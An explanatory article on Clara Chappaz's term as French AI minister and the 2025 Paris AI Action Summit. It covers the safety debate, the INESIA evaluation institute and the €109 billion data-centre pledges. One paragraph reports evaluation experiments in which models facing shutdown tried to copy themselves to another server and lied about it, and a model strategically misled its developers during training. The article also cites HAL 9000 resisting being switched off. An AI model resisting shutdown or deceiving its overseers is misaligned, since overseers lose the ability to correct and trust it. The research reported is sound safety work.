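# Clara Chappaz as French minister for AI and digital affairs and the Paris AI Action Summit

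## What was Clara Chappaz's job, and who ran the Paris summit?

Clara Chappaz, a French official and former start-up executive, was France's junior minister for artificial intelligence and digital affairs from 21 September 2024 to 5 October 2025. France had had digital ministers for years, but hers was the first government post with AI in its title. On 10 and 11 February 2025, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of political leaders, companies, researchers and non-governmental organisations. Around the time of the summit, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, helped found a public-interest AI foundation called Current AI, and pressed for simpler European rules on AI.

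President Emmanuel Macron decided to hold the AI summit, and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, prepared it. Macron had chosen Bouverot six months before Clara Chappaz took office as AI minister, and Chappaz mostly did not run the summit.

Chappaz came to politics from online retail and start-ups, with no background in AI research or regulation. She worked for Zalora in Southeast Asia and Lyst in London, and was chief business officer of Vestiaire Collective, which resells luxury clothes, according to the biography in Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*. Her most relevant experience for the ministry was directing the French Tech Mission, the government's team for start-ups. She held that post from November 2021 to September 2024 as an employee of the economy ministry, according to the declaration of interests she filed in 2025. When she became minister,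 the Euronews reporter Davies, in *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest*, highlighted a voluntary parity pact from those years that more than 700 start-ups had signed. It required boards to be at least 20 per cent women by 2025 and all managers to be trained on diversity, discrimination and harassment.

### A junior post in two ministries

A French junior minister is attached to a full minister rather than running her own ministry. She can call on that minister's departments, and a decree lists the matters she handles. Chappaz held both junior ranks, secretary of state and the higher rank of minister delegate.

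The French government's *Décret du 21 septembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024) made Clara Chappaz secretary of state under Patrick Hetzel, the minister for higher education and research, in Michel Barnier's government. Her name is the last of the 39 listed. She could attend the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting that the president chairs, only for business within her portfolio. The same limit applied to eleven of the fifteen ministers delegate in the decree, so holding that higher title would not by itself have let her attend for other business.

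The choice of ministry drew more criticism. Her predecessor, Marina Ferrari, had reported to the economy ministry. In a written question to Chappaz of 8 October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe said that many experts had already found the economy ministry too narrow a home for digital policy, and argued that the research ministry was narrower still. He also objected to the new title, because AI is only one part of digital technology and putting it first suggested that the government would favour it over the rest, when cybersecurity and digital sovereignty were pressing. He asked what resources she would have for all her responsibilities, from EU platform rules to online harassment.

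Her job had changed by the time an answer appeared on 11 March 2025. Parliament brought down Barnier's government in December 2024, and the next prime minister, François Bayrou, kept her on and promoted her. The French government (2024) listed her on 23 December as minister delegate under Éric Lombard, the minister for the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty. His ministry also housed the ministers for industry and energy and for the public accounts, which made it a much better place to run AI policy, since that policy depends on companies, electricity and data centres.

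According to the reply to Latombe, her duties there included supporting the French digital industry, helping companies and public services go digital, and ensuring that EU law on platforms, digital markets and network security was applied. She also oversaw a French law on the regulation of online space and worked on harassment and digital inclusion. Only one of the duties it lists was specific to AI. She was to steer the policies meant to develop and spread an AI that is "ethical, sovereign and competitive", in line with the national strategy and the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation.

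Chappaz told deputies on 18 March 2025 that Macron's AI strategy dated from 2018 and that two successive plans had put €2.5 billion into the field (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). Latombe had asked what resources she had, and her reply named no budget or staff. On this evidence, her post made a minister answerable for AI but did little more.

In practice she shared many decisions. While she was at the research ministry, a draft decree on switching between cloud providers made her and the industry minister jointly responsible for carrying it out. In her last weeks in office, she, Bayrou and Lombard signed the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national* (2025). When a deputy asked her about the cost of energy for AI, she said she would pass the detailed questions to Marc Ferracci, the minister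 for industry and energy. She told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that, on cyber defence, several administrations were contributing to the review of national strategy under Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister.

The decrees defining her powers also came late. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025 relative à la mobilité professionnelle* (2025), an opinion from France's authority for transparency in public life, cites a decree of 7 November 2024 for the research ministry and another of 31 January 2025 for the economy ministry. She had therefore been in office for nearly seven weeks, and had already taken a bill to the cabinet, before the first decree was issued. The second came ten days before the summit.

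### Who prepared the summit

The Paris summit was the third in a series, after the United Kingdom's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in May 2024, which both focused on the safety of advanced AI. Bouverot told deputies on 5 February 2025 that Macron had decided to hold a French summit after Bletchley Park, more than a year in advance (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025).

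Bouverot is an engineer and company director who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. She had co-chaired the commission that published its report on French AI policy in March 2024, and Macron asked her to organise the summit that month, according to a manual by the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). From the summer of 2024, five contact groups worked on the summit's five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

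By then the summit also had a secretariat-general, and the French Economy Ministry's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024) assigned it a part-time budget adviser. The order still calls the event the 2025 summit on the *sécurité* of AI, a French word that covers both safety and security; "action" replaced it later. When Chappaz joined the government in September, the summit already had an envoy, a secretariat, a set of themes and groups working on those themes.

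Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit. *Rapport Sommet de l'IA* (2026), from the École de guerre économique (EGE) in Paris, describes it as a joint presidency of France and India. Macron also announced the €109 billion. Bouverot presented the preparations publicly. She wrote an introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, and five days before the opening she told deputies what the organisers wanted from the final declaration and that they would launch two initiatives, the foundation and a coalition for sustainable AI.

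Other ministers handled parts of the surrounding programme, which ran from 6 to 11 February according to the French Foreign Ministry. Rachida Dati, the culture minister, organised a cultural weekend. Laurent Marcangeli, the civil service minister, presented the plan for AI in public services. Bayrou chaired an interministerial committee that set the government's domestic priorities for AI.

That leaves little credited to Chappaz by name. She told the deputies in March that she had travelled abroad before the summit, and that researchers, entrepreneurs and members of governments there had told her they wanted to join the French approach to AI. She did not say which countries she had visited. In her opening account, she described the rest of the preparation using "we", which might mean her ministry, the government or France. The official list of her duties, published exactly a month after the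 summit closed, does not mention the summit.

It is less clear who handled the diplomacy. Bouverot said before the summit that "we" were seeking a declaration that reflected a consensus on inclusive AI, which suggests that the envoy's team worked on the text. Chappaz did not claim any part in drafting it in her opening account. Neither that account nor the list of duties shows whether she chaired a session or negotiated with any delegation.

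Her role is much clearer after the summit. An envoy is not a member of the government, so the foreign affairs committee called the minister to explain the results. The committee's acting chair asked how she would follow up France's commitments and whether the countries that had refused to sign the declaration might still do so. Chappaz answered for the whole summit, including the parts that others had run. She said more investors had come forward since the summit and the government would study their proposals, with 35 sites available for data centres. With Dati, she had also announced a consultation between AI companies and the cultural sector, in which payment for authors was the contentious issue.

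On 12 June 2025, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, Chappaz announced a national council for AI and digital technology (CIANum), as ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reported. CIANum replaced an advisory council on digital affairs that dated from 2011. Its co-chairs were Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. The council describes itself as an independent body attached to the minister for AI, with a remit to study the effects of digital technology and AI on society, the economy and the regions.

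### The programme at home

Chappaz's own hand is easiest to see in a bill that is only partly about AI. She presented the bill on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity to the cabinet on 15 October 2024 and defended it in the Senate, which adopted it on 12 March 2025. It puts three pieces of EU legislation into effect in France:

- The directive on critical entities requires operators to plan for continuity under attack, and brings in new sectors such as sanitation, heating networks and hydrogen.
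- NIS 2, the directive on network security, puts stronger duties on 15,000 organisations in fields such as health, energy, water and waste.
- DORA, a regulation for the financial sector, concerns the ability of financial firms to withstand digital disruption.

Critical organisations would also have to report incidents to the national cybersecurity agency. In arguing for the bill, Chappaz cited the agency's count of nearly twelve incidents a day in 2024, 15 per cent more than the year before. She expected the National Assembly to take up the bill in June 2025.

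On AI, Chappaz was carrying out a government-wide programme. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), which has a foreword by Bayrou, covers infrastructure, talent, public services and the public's own use of AI. Its main target for talent was to train 100,000 people for AI jobs by 2030, with €360 million for nine centres of excellence around the country. Pupils in two secondary-school years, aged about 13 and 15, were to have AI lessons from September 2025. Chappaz promised every civil service employee an AI tool, and each ministry was to publish a plan in June for its own use of AI.

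Chappaz was more directly involved in the "AI cafés", public discussions where people can ask about AI, say what worries them and gain enough confidence to try it. She hosted several, including one at the Paris agricultural show, and said they should reach two million people. She argued to the deputies that thirteen million people in France already struggle with digital tools, and that AI could leave them further behind if the state did nothing to help. The day before, she had seen a gap in AI use within a single hospital, where the youngest junior doctors drew up their rotas with AI and some of their colleagues never used it.

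Before Chappaz took office, a scheme called IA Booster France 2030 had been helping the heads of small firms find uses for AI since the summer of 2024. Her plan to get more businesses to use AI, "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), followed in July 2025. The figures of 100,000 trainees and two million café visitors are targets, which she gave to parliament barely a month after the summit.

### After October 2025

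Bayrou lost a confidence vote on 8 September 2025, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers until 5 October, the end date HATVP lists for Chappaz. The Fondation France-Asie biography ends her term in September and lists her two ranks in the wrong order. Naïma Moutchou held the portfolio for a week. On 12 October the French government (2025) gave it to Anne Le Hénanff, again as a minister delegate at the economy ministry with AI in the title.

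On 7 November Chappaz asked HATVP to clear a one-person consulting company, ysia, that would advise businesses and public bodies. Before HATVP answered, a decree of 10 December made her France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. HATVP cleared the company six days later, on conditions. She may not work for, or lobby, the departments she had used as secretary of state until 23 December 2027, nor those she had used as minister delegate until 5 October 2028. HATVP also invited her to consult it before taking any client in AI or digital technology for three years after leaving office. It gave no view on combining the company with her post as ambassador, which was a matter for her superiors.

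As ambassador, she was part of the foreign ministry, and her work was closer to summit diplomacy than much of what she had done as minister. She spoke for French aims after the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit, and travelled with the presidential delegation to Japan and South Korea in 2026.

Perreau's *Clara Chappaz* (2026), published in the newspaper Les Echos on 24 July 2026, reported that Chappaz was becoming an adviser to Macron. On 24 August the cabinet named the diplomat Adrien Abecassis to succeed her as ambassador, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026), dated 4 September, gives her new title as adviser for attractiveness, digital affairs and AI. "Attractiveness" is the official word for drawing investors to France. The job covers the promotion of French technology companies,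 digital sovereignty and the protection of minors online.

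## How did the Paris summit treat the risks of AI, and what did Chappaz say about them?

The Paris summit treated safety as one topic among several. The British government had focused its 2023 Bletchley Park meeting on catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or future systems escaping human control. Bouverot and her team put safety under "trust in AI", one of the summit's five themes. The agenda did not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

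The organisers also asked less of companies than those of earlier summits had. At Bletchley Park, a handful of developers agreed to give governments priority access to new models for safety testing. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems, and to publish their methods in time for the Paris meeting. Bouverot wanted no new pledges. She said companies had already made "quite a lot of commitments", and the task now was to make these consistent with each other and with existing rules.

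### Why loss of control was left out

Bouverot explained her reasons in an interview published four days before the summit opened. She said of the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, "There's no evidence of ..." She thought the Bletchley Park summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that public debate had since moved on to effects people could already see. She wanted the Paris summit to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

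She made a similar argument to deputies on 5 February, though without mentioning loss of control. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she said the organisers had tried to make AI more concrete by showing it at work in health, industry, climate and education. She argued that people who understand AI and try it out come to see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks, and fear it less. When a deputy raised students' use of ChatGPT for their coursework, Bouverot thanked her for showing how far the discussion had moved from science fiction to real cases. She also had an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, which may have given the organisers a further reason to avoid alarming scenarios.

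The science was less settled than Bouverot's remarks suggest. On 29 January 2025, researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The researchers found broad agreement that existing systems could not yet escape control. But experts disagreed widely about whether systems would be able to in the next several years, which some thought implausible and others likely. Bouverot's claim matches the first finding but omits the second, which matters more for a meeting meant to prepare governments for future systems.

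Two experiments from December 2024 also count against "no evidence". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, placed leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to a new server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed that a version of Claude strategically misled its developers during training. These models attempted some of the things that loss of control would require, but the researchers had constructed the situations and no model escaped, so the results do not show that loss of control was close.

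In the second edition of the report, from February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape control, but found them improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Bouverot's claim, already too strong when she made it, was harder to defend a year later.

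### What the countries signed

The Paris statement is non-binding and covers only civilian uses of AI. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without concentrated markets
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

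Few of these come with a task. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both UN projects. Nine of the countries had also launched a public-interest AI platform.

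Safety takes up one short paragraph of the summit's statement. In the English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", such as disinformation, which are the only specific danger in the paragraph. The statement does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or tests that a model should pass before release.

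Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee on 18 March that the declaration aimed to regulate the use of algorithms "in sensitive fields" (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025)), but no passage in the declaration does this.

Accounts of how many countries signed the declaration differ, but the best figure is 58. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the Commission of the African Union, and the Canadian list is the same. An English release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists 58 countries and 15 organisations. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, reported more than 60 nations. At the March hearing, a deputy from Macron's party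 put the figure at over a hundred, probably because she confused the signatories with the participants, who came from more than 100 countries. Some of the smaller differences may be due to timing, because the Élysée said on 11 February that more countries could still join, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported.

### Why the UK and the US refused

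The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. But a spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that the UK had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

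Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with in the statement. Britain's complaint makes more sense as an objection to what the statement left out. The statement does not mention national security, and its passage on governance mostly refers to work in other forums. It is still unclear why a government would refuse a non-binding text it largely agreed with. At the March hearing, the committee's acting chair suggested that Britain wanted to keep room for its own AI industry to grow. Chappaz did not address that suggestion, but said that Britain had been closely involved in the preparatory work, that talks were continuing, and that France hoped to win it over.

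The United States gave no formal reasons. The Law Gazette judged that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", with Britain finding the statement too vague and Washington disliking international efforts to regulate AI in general. The evidence for the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February.

Vance gave his first major policy speech in office at the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities for American policy: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and pursuing growth that benefits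 workers. Vance compared AI to the steam engine, warned that overregulation could prevent this new industrial revolution, and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology firms.

He also warned that countries that took cheap technology from authoritarian states would be chaining themselves to a master that wanted to "seize your information infrastructure", DW reported. China, a likely target of that remark, signed the Paris statement.

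Vance left after speaking and missed Macron's closing address. Macron agreed with him about cutting red tape but said that trustworthy AI still needed regulation. When a left-wing deputy brought up Vance's speech in March, Chappaz answered that companies wanting to grow in Europe must follow European rules. Neither Macron nor Chappaz was defending the safety agenda of the earlier summits. In Paris, France and the United States disagreed about regulation and market power, but they hardly differed on whether extreme risks deserved a prominent place.

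### The dispute over safety

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also thought it had done too little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had said beforehand that people who worked on safety thought France had downgraded the subject. He thought this signaled that France wanted to "charge ahead" and would put no obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI compared the plans to "a French industry fair".

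Their best argument is that heads of government rarely meet to discuss AI, and should not have used the summit for other things if there was even a modest chance that AI would soon surpass human intelligence in almost everything. A few weeks before the summit, Amodei had said this could happen as soon as 2026. Bengio made the argument using the precautionary principle, under which governments act to prevent a severe harm before scientists agree about it. Bouverot, by contrast, had asked for evidence and consensus first.

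The critics also had reason to complain about follow-up. The companies that made commitments in Seoul were due to present their risk-management plans at the Paris summit, but governments only "note" those commitments in their statement. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had warned that commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words". He suggested getting more Chinese companies to sign, since only one, Zhipu, had done so.

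The organisers could point to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley Park had drawn representatives of 29 governments and a few companies. Chappaz told deputies that France had invited the whole world, including countries with no AI companies, because a few large firms should not control a technology with such wide effects. Governments of countries without AI companies have good reason to care more about access, jobs and energy than about how models built elsewhere behave.

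Many researchers also thought that the Bletchley Park summit had got the balance wrong. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was there, found its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that such concerns had drowned out others and gave policymakers little they could act on. Critics like them worry about harms that have already occurred, such as biased algorithms and disinformation. In *Expert Comment*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argued that the Paris summit had missed an opportunity for global governance, but they called the move away from the safety framing a "welcome shift".

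The wider agenda did bring in more countries, with 58 signing in Paris compared with some 28 at Bletchley Park. But China was already among the 28, and the United States and the United Kingdom, home to most of the leading Western developers, signed at Bletchley Park but not in Paris. The organisers could also have combined a broad agenda with attention to safety. Anderljung proposed tying help with AI for poorer countries to safety practices, and Bengio said he fully embraced the aim of spreading AI's benefits. The broad agenda explains why safety was only one of five themes, but not why loss of control had no place within that theme. The subject still came up in Paris. Adamson and Madhani reported that Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer who oversees NATO's modernisation, warned that people would "lose control of everything" without some future means of controlling AI.

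### What Chappaz said about risk

Chappaz defended the summit's record on safety in the hearing of 18 March. She said that although its title, unlike those of its predecessors, did not contain the word "safety", the summit had put *sécurité* "at the heart of the issues". She was answering the acting chair's question about how the state should respond to terrorists and organised criminals who use AI, and she ended by saying that international cooperation would help France to fight criminals on equal terms. Her claim is easiest to accept if *sécurité* means security, since France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a guide for the summit on the cyber risks of AI systems, and 19 international partners co-signed it. The claim fits poorly with the summit's agenda and statement if it is about the safety of advanced models.

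In the same answer she said that only the uses of a technology, not the technology itself, can be good or bad, and she presented this as the reason the AI Act concentrates on uses. This principle works well for the dangers she discussed most, in which somebody has a bad purpose and the state can try to detect and stop them. She gave the example of a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's President Zelensky appeared to tell his country to lay down its arms, and she also mentioned attackers who poison a model's training data. She noted, however, that according to ANSSI hostile actors do not necessarily need AI to interfere in another country's affairs.

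The principle works badly for loss of control, where the danger comes from how the system itself behaves, even if the operator's purpose is harmless. A government that looks only at uses would have no reason to test a model for deception until someone put it to a sensitive use. The AI Act goes beyond uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Chappaz's fullest statement on the risks of AI outside parliament is a short essay in Firmin Le Bodo, Le Hénanff and colleagues' *l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue of the magazine of Horizons, a centre-right party. She opens by saying that her job is not to promote progress but to say what "we" want to do with it. She then cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which would rather kill than let the crew unplug it, and the machine in *Ex Machina*, which she says manipulates people's emotions better than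 many spin doctors. She writes that *Terminator* is now "a nostalgia, not a warning", and that this cultural change obliges people to be vigilant.

HAL's refusal to be switched off is a classic example of loss of control, but Chappaz does not ask whether a real system might behave that way. She is worried about how quietly AI has entered public life. It drafts administrative reports, assesses pupils' performance, is used in election campaigns and sometimes reads court decisions before people do. She fears that people will give up responsibility to machines and that nobody will answer for the results. Her remedy is political. She calls the AI Act a "civilisational choice" that shows Europe can accept AI without making it an authority, and she wants AI to be "serious, regulated, democratic". This position is stricter than much of what she said about competitiveness.

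Others in the same issue were more direct. Aurélie Jean, a computational scientist, said that AI would not exterminate humanity and that such talk distracts from discrimination, environmental costs and changes to work. Édouard Philippe, the former prime minister who leads Horizons, also doubted that AI would turn against people, but asked how to make sure it "does not escape our control".

### INESIA

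The government's main institutional answer to AI risk was INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which Chappaz announced on 31 January 2025. It links four existing bodies, as LNE (2025) explains:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
- PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems

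According to InDiplomacy, it is led by the secretariat-general for defence and national security, which is under the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Campus France notes that the government created no new legal structure for it.

Chappaz said at the launch that the institute would help to understand AI models, build trust and let everyone use AI with confidence. In March she gave deputies a more exact list of what its member bodies can do. They can assess how secure and transparent models are, especially where the state's own security is at stake, and whether they comply with the AI Act. They can also help commercial evaluators judge how well models perform. Although France dropped "safety" from the summit's name, it takes part through INESIA in the international network of AI safety institutes, which share methods for testing models. The network is the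 main technical effort to come out of the earlier summits.

Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked what resources INESIA would have. She feared it would be "a small observatory" with no weight against the information warfare of the great powers. Chappaz replied that the government had taken a pragmatic approach, pooling the strengths of existing institutes instead of paying for another one. D'Intorni had also warned against uncontrolled public spending on AI, and Chappaz addressed that concern better than the question about resources, since she gave no budget or staff numbers. Pooling gave France experienced testers from the start, and LNE had worked on measuring AI for over 15 years. But evaluating the most advanced models takes specialists and computing power, and each of the four bodies already had other work.

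### From Paris to New Delhi

The Indian organisers of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, kept the broad approach and put more emphasis on development, under the headings of people, planet and progress. One of their seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI". The declaration again relied on voluntary initiatives, and this time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, as did China.

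## What were the €109 billion and Current AI, and what has come of them?

The €109 billion was the total that private companies and funds, French and foreign, planned to invest, mostly in data centres. The French state did not promise to spend it. In his speech of 10 February, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron said investors would use the summit to confirm the investments "for the years to come". He gave no common deadline, and some companies had committed only to a first phase.

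The Reuters reporter Stargardter listed the main pledges at the time. The table adds sites that the investors chose or confirmed later.

| Investor | Amount | Project |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through the fund MGX | €30–50 billion | AI campus of at least 1 gigawatt (GW), later placed at Fouju, south-east of Paris |
| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion | AI infrastructure, including a site near Cambrai in the north |
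| Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London | €10 billion for a first phase | 1 GW supercomputer, later placed at Le Bosquel in the north |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo, an American asset manager | $5 billion as a first tranche | Energy projects related to AI |
| Equinix | €630 million | Part of a plan for ten data centres around Paris and one in Bordeaux |

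These sums total about €97 billion if the Emirati pledge counts as €50 billion, and about €77 billion if it counts as €30 billion. The list is partial, but the government probably reached €109 billion by using the higher Emirati figure, which Chappaz gave deputies in March. Not all of the money was new. Amazon had already pledged €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024.

Macron personally negotiated the Emirati agreement with President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, according to Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). Economy minister Lombard and energy minister Ferracci signed the memorandum with Fluidstack. Chappaz's visible role was defending the €109 billion total in parliament.

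### Why nuclear power drew the investors

An AI data centre needs a lot of electricity at all hours. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. France's nuclear plants produce low-carbon power whatever the weather, and the country generates more electricity than it uses. Macron said investors in France could just "plug, baby, plug", in contrast to Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

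France did have a national electricity surplus. Campus IA (2025), the company developing the Fouju site, cited record net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. Chappaz said the €109 billion would pay for 3 to 4 GW of data centres. Data centres drawing 4 GW continuously would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year, or two-fifths of those exports.

Getting the power to a particular site is harder. The grid operator, RTE, often has to strengthen lines before a large new customer can run at full power, and this work tends to take the longest. At Fouju, RTE planned a first connection of 700 megawatts (MW), and anything above that would require better cables on the 400,000-volt lines. The state therefore offered investors land near strong parts of the grid, along with faster connections and permits. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reported that the state-owned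 utility EDF would also offer four of its sites. EDF later entered exclusive talks with OpCore, a joint venture of the French telecoms group iliad, about a data centre costing about €4 billion at one of these sites, a former thermal power station at Montereau.

France's cheap power gives it an advantage over its neighbours, but not over the United States. Michel Guiniot, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, told Chappaz that energy cost twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI paused a data centre project in Britain in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

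### Was it the same size as Stargate?

Stargate is the American data centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese group SoftBank announced in January 2025, at a cost of up to $500 billion over four years. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Macron said of the French total, "it's the same ratio". Chappaz repeated the argument on 18 March, telling the foreign affairs committee that France was in the same order of magnitude as Stargate after accounting for the differences in GDP and population.

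According to official statistics, French GDP in 2024 was about €2.92 trillion and American GDP was about $29.2 trillion. France had about 68.6 million people and the United States had about 340 million. At the exchange rate of February 2025, €109 billion was about $112 billion.

| | France: €109 billion | United States: Stargate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one year's GDP | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Amount per person | about $1,640 | about $1,470 |

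Chappaz's claim holds for the sums pledged. The French pledges were slightly larger than Stargate per person and more than twice as large relative to GDP. The Emirati campus alone would have matched Stargate relative to GDP.

But Stargate is a single programme, while the €109 billion combines the plans of many separate companies, so the comparison leaves out everything else that Americans were building. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), a paper from the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, reports that the largest American technology companies spent more than $100 billion on data centres and computing power in 2024 alone. It estimates that France would need 5 to 6 GW by 2028 to have a tenth of American AI computing capacity, in line with its relative GDP. That is well above the 3 to 4 GW that Chappaz cited. The paper's English version puts the investment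 France needed at €200–250 billion, and the French version (2025) puts it at €250–300 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is nearly twice the sum Macron announced.

MGX is also an investor in both the French plan and Stargate. Both totals were announced plans, so their ratio is a poor guide to which country would have working computers first.

On 11 February, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an EU plan to mobilise €200 billion. Chappaz said €50 billion of it would be public money, including €20 billion for very large centres to train AI models.

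### Objections about ownership and size

Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, told Chappaz at the March hearing that €109 billion with only a small role for the state was "not a strategy". He pointed out that the Emirati fund was also a partner in OpenAI's Stargate and France's leading AI company, Mistral, was allied with Microsoft. He asked whether the projects would be kept apart, who would control the data, and what guaranteed that centres holding French people's data would really belong to France. He suggested starting instead from the country's economic and social needs.

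Chappaz replied that these were private projects run by international companies, and that France should not fixate on who was paying. She argued that there would be no French models without computing capacity, and that the money could easily go elsewhere. The state, she said, was also building public supercomputers for researchers, including Alice-Recoque, a €300 million project with European funding. On data, she cited SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud providers, and said France was pushing for a European equivalent. She defended Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, saying that French models needed a large distributor, according to the Assemblée nationale.

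She made a strong case for France accepting foreign money, but did not say whether the French and American projects would be kept separate. Certification can protect sensitive data held in a foreign-owned building, but it does not determine who gets computing power when it is scarce or whether the owner sells the site.

In January 2026, another deputy from Le Gall's party raised the same objection in *Centre de données à Fouju* (Saint-Martin), arguing that Emirati capital, Nvidia's chips and possibly American cloud companies as tenants would deepen France's dependence. The government answered that data stored on French soil came under European law. That is a benefit of building in France, but it does not address his concern about remote American surveillance. Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, cited a forecast in a European Commission report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will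 operate 65 per cent of Europe's data centres by 2028. If so, Chappaz's critics were right to ask who would operate the data centres as well as where they would be built.

The UDR deputy Christelle D'Intorni supported the Emirati campus but worried, by contrast, that it was too small, at 1 GW against 5 GW for a Stargate data centre. She also complained that France was struggling to raise €50 billion while the Americans had $500 billion, though the two sums are roughly in proportion to the countries' GDP. Chappaz cited the total of 3 to 4 GW and said the AI experts the government had consulted put France's needs for the coming years at about that level. This was a good reply on national capacity but a weaker one on the size of a single campus, which matters to companies that want to train one very large model in one place. Campus IA also argues, in its own favour, that many scattered data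 centres might not offer the computing capacity of one large site.

### Permits, departures and construction

By late 2026 the Emirati-backed campus had most of its first permits, Brookfield had raised its pledge, and Fluidstack had left.

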